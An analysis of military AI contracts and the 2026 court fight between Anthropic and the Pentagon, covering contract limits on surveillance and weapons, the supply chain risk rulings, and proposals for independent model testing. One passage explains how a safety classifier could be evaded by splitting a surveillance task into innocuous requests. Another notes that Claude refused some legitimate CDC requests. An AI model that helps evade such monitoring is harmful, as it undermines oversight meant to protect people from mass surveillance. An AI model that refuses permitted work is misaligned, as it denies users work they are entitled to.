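But OpenAI was comparing against Anthropic's original contract, and it qualified the claim with "based on what we know". According to the appeals court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its two prohibitions. OpenAI could be right that its technical controls are stronger, even though its contract forbids less.

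### What critics say the text allows

Critics read the agreement as permitting whatever the government considers legal. Their best evidence is the weapons clause, which applies only where law or policy requires human control. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", which the government has called a flexible term. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten post whose anonymous writers consulted a national security lawyer, concludes that the contract permits any autonomous weapon the law permits.

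They also reject OpenAI's claim that a model confined to the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon. They point out that a person can fly a drone by remote control, and a model in a data center could do the same. They are right that the cloud doesn't rule out such weapons, but it does make some of them impractical, since a drone that loses its connection also loses the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that systems on cloud networks are also easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

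OpenAI's limit on weapons has also become less clear. In February it ruled out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Its July principles require people to exercise judgment over the conditions of a system's use, including the type of target, the area and the duration, but don't require a person to approve each action. OpenAI says the two statements are consistent. A drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own, within an area and for a time that a commander has set, seems to break the February rule but might satisfy the July principles.

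Another dispute concerns what happens if the rules change. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a looser rule next year wouldn't loosen the contract. The published text gives the date of Directive 3000.09, January 25, 2023, which fits that reading. But the clause on lawful purposes has no date. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman finds limited support for OpenAI's reading in the published excerpt and says the answer depends on wording that the company hasn't released.

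### Limits on paper and limits in practice

Whether a safeguard forbids anything that the law allows is a separate question from whether the lab can make the government comply with it. Tillipman points out that a clause restating the law can still be useful, because it lets the company treat an illegal use as a breach of contract. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could complain that the government had broken their agreement. Anthropic's proposed bans went further than the law, but a contractual ban doesn't itself stop a model from answering prohibited requests.

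Contract remedies are also slow. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek money later. Under an Other Transaction agreement, it has whatever dispute procedure it negotiated. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) argues that the government will often be the only party interpreting a clause when the system is used. Ending the contract afterward doesn't undo that use.

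Technical limits work faster, if the lab is allowed to keep them. The agreement permits all lawful uses, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack. The published text doesn't make clear which of these prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use. A January 2026 Pentagon memo called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as aimed at technical restrictions as well as contractual ones. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". That sounds more like bargaining power than a right to keep the limits, and it would weaken if a rival offered a better model.

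### An example: purchased data about Americans

Suppose a military office buys a year of phone location records and web browsing histories from a data broker. The records cover millions of people, many of them American. The office wants to use an AI model to link the two sets and list everyone who visited certain websites and then attended a protest.

US agencies can already buy a lot of such data without a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that letting AI analyze it in bulk could amount to mass surveillance, and that the law doesn't currently prohibit this. Until recently, the cost of hiring enough analysts to study everyone in such a collection gave people some protection.

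The meaning of "lawful" is uncertain here. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that electronic location tracking required a warrant. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, writes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them.

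OpenAI's original February clause might not stop the project. It bans "unconstrained" monitoring but ties that ban to existing authorities, and the office could reply that it had bought the data legally and followed its own procedures. An OpenAI spokesperson read the clause more strictly, saying in remarks carried by techyes that the system could not be used to analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". The company's interpretation would bar the project, but the Pentagon would have its own.

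The March amendment is a real improvement. It mentions commercially acquired data, and a search for American protesters is surely deliberate. If the office admitted what it was doing, it would struggle to defend the project under this wording.

A less explicit project could still get through. Say the office bought the data to look for foreign agents and asked the model to flag suspicious travel by anyone in it. The model would then build profiles of many Americans, and the office could call this incidental. The digital rights group EFF calls terms like "intentionally" and "deliberate" weasel words, because the government has long described its large-scale collection of Americans' communications as unintentional. To show how many people an incidental collection might include, Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million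 users. If only 1% of them were American, the purchase covered almost a million Americans.

The government has also argued for years that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. OpenAI's amendment refers to the "use" of commercial data as well as its purchase, which counts against that argument. But the published text doesn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring".

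Anthropic's proposed ban would have covered the search for protesters even if every court had approved that search. It would probably have covered the second project too, because a ban on mass surveillance applies no matter whom the office meant to watch. The parties could still have argued about how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". If Anthropic had no way to see the work, the ban would have depended on officials obeying it.

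A classifier could stop either project at once, whatever the contract said, but only if it detected what the work was for. It could miss an analyst's request to match rows in two unlabeled tables, because nothing in the request mentions Americans or protests. The office could also split the job into hundreds of small requests, each harmless on its own. Cleared OpenAI staff might notice the pattern if they could see enough of the work. In February OpenAI said its setup would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected its limits, but in its July principles it accepted that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings. Google's agreement reportedly allows the government to ask the company to help change the filter.

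The strongest arrangement would combine Anthropic's explicit ban with OpenAI's technical control and enough access to detect violations. None of the three labs is known to have all of these.

### Whether a lab's presence has changed anything

Supporters of this view need to show that a lab's involvement changed what the government did. Such evidence might be a surveillance project that the Pentagon dropped because a model refused to help, or a weapon that it delayed because a lab's engineers showed it was unreliable. Seminars, embedded staff and contract clauses could have this effect, but their existence doesn't show that they did.

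Anthropic had the longest record on classified networks. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that, to the company's knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. That is a good reply to the claim that these limits hampered soldiers, but it also means Anthropic knew of no mission that the limits had prevented or altered. The limits may have deterred officials from asking for forbidden uses, but there is no public evidence either way.

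OpenAI can point to changes in its contract as signs of influence over the terms. Within three days of the first announcement, it got the Pentagon to address purchased data and to leave out the intelligence agencies. If its account of the disputed "minimal refusal rates" draft is correct, it also kept that wording out of the final text. However, Tillipman attributes the March amendments to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. OpenAI had to be a party to the contract to amend it, but much of the pressure came from people outside the negotiations, who could object only because the company had published some of the terms.

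OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. Two months later, Google signed a more permissive agreement, according to Axios. Google may have been offered OpenAI's terms and chosen not to insist on them, but either way, those terms didn't become a minimum for the industry.

Better evidence may exist that the public can't see. OpenAI says its decisions about particular government uses will build up into a kind of "case law", which it promises to share within the company. It is also planning tools to help official overseers examine the records behind AI-assisted decisions, though only authorized government officials would see the findings. Inspectors general and congressional committees may therefore be the first outsiders able to check whether a lab's safeguards have ever stopped anything.

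## The view that the government should set the limits

The Pentagon objects to the idea that a lab's safeguards should block any lawful use. On this view, elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and a supplier's usage policy shouldn't add restrictions. People who hold this view also worry about conflicts of interest on the company's side, since a lab might put its own values or public image ahead of the soldiers who depend on its product.

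### The case for public authority

The main argument for this view is accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off a program's money, and courts can halt a program that breaks the law. The public has no comparable power over the head of an AI company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this point in a February 2026 post, writing that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the post in full.

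If each lab kept its own list of forbidden uses, the rules for a military program would also depend on which lab supplied its model, and they could change whenever the Pentagon switched suppliers.

A company that sells trucks to the army may say how much weight they can carry, but it doesn't choose where the army drives them. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons resembles a weight limit, because the company mainly argues that its models aren't reliable enough for that use. Its ban on mass domestic surveillance is closer to choosing where the trucks go. Supporters of public authority could add that even a weight limit is only advice, since a commander may decide to overload a truck in an emergency and answer for it later.

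They also worry that a company's limits could endanger troops during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote in a March 2026 memo that the military would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Offering exceptions is more generous than a flat ban, but a unit under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and its commander needs to know beforehand what the software will do.

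Joel Thayer (2026) calls the problem "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief supporting the government.

The Pentagon can hold this view without wanting the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans". He also said it didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By its own account, the Pentagon was arguing about who should set the limits, not defending plans for either use.

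### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits for as long as it had used Claude. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after eighteen months of vetting, while those limits were in place. The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December 4, Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language.

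On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In a memo on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order came under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and it made no exception for suppliers whose limits the Pentagon had already accepted.

Both sides also argued their case publicly. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject in a newspaper interview on February 12. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

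Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or make it supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

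At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

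Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. On March 2, the Treasury secretary announced that his department was dropping it.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

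Anthropic went to court on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her while she considered the case. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

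Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on a new model, Mythos, and discussed working with the White House on it. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos. By early October, the Pentagon was saying it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven Smart System.

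### Two laws with different wording

The two designations had similar effects but rested on laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Anthropic could challenge one designation in an ordinary federal court, but could challenge the other only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
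| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The California case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

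### The California ruling

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused § 3252.

Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government didn't dispute that its measures would discourage people from speaking. It argued that a contract negotiation isn't protected speech, and that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Lin disagreed on both points. Michael's memo said the risk Anthropic posed had increased partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". For two years before the quarrel became public, the Pentagon had praised Claude and never called Anthropic's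 limits a security risk.

Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it governs. Lin held that this leniency didn't apply because a customer can end a contract but can't order other companies to boycott the seller. She also found that Anthropic would have won even under the test that favors the government more.

Her reasoning is most convincing on the president's order and the boycott, which went far beyond the military. The agencies that stopped using Claude included the regulator of the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Her reasoning is less convincing on the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied the threat to the contract term. This suggests the term mattered a good deal, although Amodei had been arguing the point in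 public since January.

On due process, Lin found that Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its terms but had no chance to answer the charge that it might sabotage its own product. An answer could have mattered, because Michael assumed in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat, and the company had undisputed evidence that it couldn't.

Lin read the text of § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which was inconsistent with sabotage.

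The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law requires a reasoned finding that no less intrusive measure would work, and Hegseth had only asserted one. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. He said his office had taken over such assessments after a reorganization, but he didn't claim that anyone had changed the regulation. Whatever his motives, Michael had a conflict of interest in the everyday sense, because he was judging how dangerous a company was while negotiating with it for better contract terms.

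Finally, Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. The memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result and called it final, and the government's explanation changed during the case. She didn't accept every claim, because Anthropic failed to show that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies had taken only interim steps or none. The order also leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

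### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the broader law, § 4713. Under that law, the head of an agency may exclude a supplier after finding in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. In urgent cases, the agency may act first and hear the supplier's objections afterward.

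Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also relied on a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

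These facts would support the designation only if a supplier that openly restricts its own product can be a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that the definition requires ill intent, because Congress wrote it to stop hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas rejected this argument, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. He read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes a motive. What counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

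These definitions cover a lot of ordinary business. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software that locks when more people log in than the contract allows. The company does this openly, to get paid. It still controls the product's operation so as to decline to allow its use, which is enough under Katsas's reading of the two verbs. The definition of a supply chain risk would therefore no longer protect any vendor that uses license keys. The defense secretary couldn't lawfully exclude them all, however, because he would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary and that nothing milder would do.

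Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She concluded from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" its product as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

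The text partly supports each side. People usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, which favors Henderson. In Katsas's favor, Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one has "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one item in the list. Still, if Congress meant to cover a supplier's openly stated contract terms, this was an odd way to do it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

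The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. On speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The two rulings disagree less than their language suggests. Lin applied a law about adversaries, while the D.C. Circuit applied one about any person. Lin also had to judge a government-wide ban and a boycott, which are hard to explain as a dispute over a military contract. But the courts do disagree about the Pentagon's motives. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing a critic, whereas the D.C. Circuit thought it was rejecting a supplier's terms. The evidence points to both motives, so the outcome depends largely on how much proof a court demands from the government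 and how far it defers on national security.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit, rather than a three-judge panel, to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in late November, and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the dissent makes a rehearing more plausible.

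### Could Anthropic have interfered with an operation?

The evidence doesn't support the most alarming claim against Anthropic, that it could switch Claude off or change it during a battle. In a court declaration of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor and then can't access, alter or shut it down, or see what users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, keeps risk scores for requests, but Anthropic can't read them and the monitoring can't block anything. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, with no technical barrier to enforce them.

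Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. The government later argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. At a hearing on July 30, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that such changes would be hard to find, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

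Nobody can fully inspect a large model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao both raised this at the May argument, where Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box". But every lab's models are opaque, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The Pentagon didn't show that its tests would miss a planted flaw.

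A more ordinary worry is that Claude might refuse a legitimate request because of its training, as happened in 2025 when the commercial version turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the California record indicates that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A refusal in combat could do far more harm. Tests can catch many refusals in advance, but they can't cover every request that a soldier might make.

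Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit gave different weight to the dispute over the overseas operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use there in a conversation with another contractor. Lin noted that Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that the episode had left the Pentagon uncertain. Such uncertainty gives a customer good reason to look for another supplier, but it is weak evidence that the current supplier would sabotage anything.

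The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with its fear of interference. If OpenAI controls its filters as fully as it says, it has more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or it may think the clause allowing all lawful purposes is enough protection. Either explanation would mean that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's terms and attitude than to what the company could do to the software.

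### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

No one in the dispute denies that the Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, lists the ordinary ways to stop using a supplier. The government can end a contract for its own convenience, decline to renew one, or tell the main contractor on a project not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. In an extreme case, it can try to bar a company from government work under the laws written for that purpose.

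The Pentagon replied that ordinary methods wouldn't deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since Claude could still reach the military inside another company's product. Claude had entered classified networks this way, through Palantir. The subcontractor problem is the best argument for using a special power, but Lin noted that Michael never mentioned it in his memo, and that the record contained no explanation of why instructions to particular contractors would have failed.

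Even if the Pentagon needed a power that reached subcontractors, it didn't need the government's other measures. Just Security points out that § 3252 gives the secretary no control over a contractor's use of a designated company for other purposes, such as running the contractor's own IT systems. Hegseth's ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government admitted in court that no statute authorized the ban, and it didn't try to defend the ban.

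This is a problem for the public authority view on its own terms, because if the law should decide rather than anyone's private preferences, it must also bind the officials who buy the software. In a brief, Hwang and Roland of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, accept that the power to exclude risky suppliers "deserves serious respect" but stress that Congress attached procedures and conditions to it. Thayer himself writes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". That is hard to reconcile with how Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic. They attacked its politics and its "arrogance", and tried to cut it off from customers with no connection to the war.

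The view also depends on the law addressing how the government may use AI. Hegseth's January directive came from the executive branch, and Congress has written few rules for military AI. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Where the law sets no limit, an "any lawful use" term leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the model. Those officials answer to an elected president, but if a program is classified, voters and most members of Congress may never learn of the decision.

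The Pentagon was also exercising public authority when it signed its earlier contracts. Government officials had accepted Anthropic's two limits and worked under them since 2024. A limit in a contract doesn't overrule the state, because the state has agreed to it and can refuse it next time. The objection to private limits is much stronger when a supplier imposes them after delivery, or when the government has no other supplier. In February, Hegseth said he had "many other vendors to choose from".

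His two threats have a similar problem. Lin thought it contradictory to call Anthropic a danger to national security while threatening to force it to work for the military. The two positions aren't entirely contradictory, since a country can fear a supplier because it depends on it. The public authority argument could support compelling a company to supply something essential in an emergency, if Congress has provided for it, but doesn't easily support banning the company from selling to civilian agencies for declining.

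The case for public authority therefore justifies the Pentagon in asking for an "any lawful use" term and in choosing another supplier when a lab refuses. It doesn't justify the president's order or the boycott. The exclusion under § 4713 is less clear-cut, and whether Congress authorized it depends largely on which reading of "manipulate" prevails.

### What the rulings mean for labs that publish safety limits

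The D.C. Circuit's ruling is likely to matter more in the next dispute than Lin's decision, which comes from a single trial court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere. If the Pentagon relies on § 4713 alone, the supplier has to bring its challenge in the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling is now precedent. The Pentagon would have little reason to use the older law again.

Under that precedent, a lab can't defend a restriction by showing that it had a good reason. When Katsas described how Anthropic restricts Claude, he listed its training to refuse help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, along with the broader principles Anthropic teaches the model. He didn't call those refusals a danger, but every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so each "controls" its product in Katsas's sense. The secretary would still need to show that an exclusion was necessary, but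 courts will defer to him on much of that, so whether a lab is excluded may depend in practice on whether the Pentagon trusts it.

Both rulings leave a lab free to argue in public for regulation, or to say that its models aren't ready for autonomous weapons, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives it much less protection if it writes a limit on that use into a contract and refuses to remove it. This difference encourages labs to keep their public principles but drop them from their contracts. A published limit is a much weaker safety claim than it appears if it doesn't apply to the customer most likely to test it, and outsiders usually can't check whether it does, because the contracts are secret.

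A lab might also say less in public. In his memo, Michael treated Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk, and a company that read it could reasonably decide to keep its next disagreement with the Pentagon private. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies made a similar prediction to the California court, saying that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about how to prevent misuse.

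Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A lab can therefore lose business that the designation doesn't cover.

A careful lab could try to avoid this by settling its limits before delivery, telling the Pentagon what the model will refuse, and offering an orderly exit if they can't agree. Anthropic had done much of this. Its limits were in its contracts from the start, the Pentagon tested each model, and Amodei offered to help with a transition. A lab that wants firm limits can still decline military work from the beginning, and Thayer accepts its right to do so. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might not always accept that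 refusal either.

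## The view that independent tests should decide who may sell

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over which of them should decide what Claude was fit to do. Several policy groups would give part of that decision to an independent tester, because a lab wants to make the sale and an agency that has promised to adopt AI quickly wants the purchase to succeed. The tester would evaluate the model first, and a bad result would have consequences.

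Testing could settle only part of the dispute. A tester could measure whether models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which was Amodei's main doubt about such weapons, but no test can establish whether a government should use AI to watch its own citizens.

### Two proposals for mandatory review

On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a security review. A large developer would have to submit each new model to an evaluation based on CAISI's methods and get a "greenlight for release" before it could sell to the government. The evaluation would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

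The rule would apply to companies that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models (the most advanced ones) in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group chose dollar thresholds because a model's abilities now depend partly on the software around it, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date. Godoy reports in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that California uses a similar threshold for safety reporting.

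Like the labs' own safety frameworks, this review would measure how dangerous a model is if misused, not how well it does the government's work, so Grok's antisemitic posts would not have counted against it.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants a stronger penalty. The government would keep models that fail off the market, as it does with unsafe cars and medicines. Sexton suggests that either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. Congress is considering the use of licensed private auditors in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

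A contract condition would be easier to adopt, since a customer can set terms for what it buys without regulating a whole industry, but it would reach fewer companies. A lab with little federal business could ignore it, because contract terms bind only the parties who sign them, as Tillipman says of procurement rules generally. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to put the review into law, because the next president could easily reverse an executive order.

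### The rules agencies already have

Federal agencies already have to test some of their AI. On April 3, 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (OMB), issued one memorandum governing how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and another governing how they buy it (M-25-22).

The stricter requirements in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If the agency can't examine a commercial model's code, it can send the model questions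 and study the answers. The agency must then monitor the system, train its users and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements. It must also stop if it can't properly reduce the risks.

The buying rules add a useful protection against a vendor that tailors its product to the test. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test products before they award a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable", and to keep the right to test them afterward. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble the data the product will handle in real use and which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. Suppose a veterans' hospital wants software that helps review colonoscopies. It could set aside recordings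 from its own patients, check the software against its doctors' findings, and repeat the check every six months with new recordings. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but should then, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

### What the rules exempt and who enforces them

Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system. That legal category includes classified networks, weapons, and command and control, but not routine office work. The strict rules for high-impact AI therefore don't apply to a model that helps the Army choose targets, which would surely be high-impact but is exempt because of the system it runs on. They also don't apply to a model that fills in travel forms on GenAI.mil, which may not be exempt but isn't high-impact. The Pentagon does have policies of its own, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous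 weapons.

Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules or the buying rules. Agencies can run small, short pilots without meeting the high-impact requirements if their Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

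The buying rules apply to contracts solicited from about the end of September 2025 and to renewals after that. GSA had already made its $1 and 42-cent deals by then, so the rules may not cover them until the deals are extended.

Agencies mostly enforce the memoranda's requirements on themselves. OMB can demand reports and hold reviews, but M-25-21 doesn't create rights for the public. A person who lost a benefit because of an untested model would have to sue under another law. The memoranda don't bind labs directly, so an agency has to write what it needs into the contract.

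The high-impact requirements, which agencies had to meet by April 3, 2026, made some of them stop using AI tools. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired or pulled back four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended anything that fell short.

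The Energy Department complied by reclassifying two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. That may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights, but the agency making the decision wanted to keep the tools. Five departments hadn't posted an update and didn't reply to the reporters. They included Homeland Security, Justice and Commerce, the department that houses CAISI.

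### What CAISI can and can't do

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the United States has to an official tester of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with it in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both have since updated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

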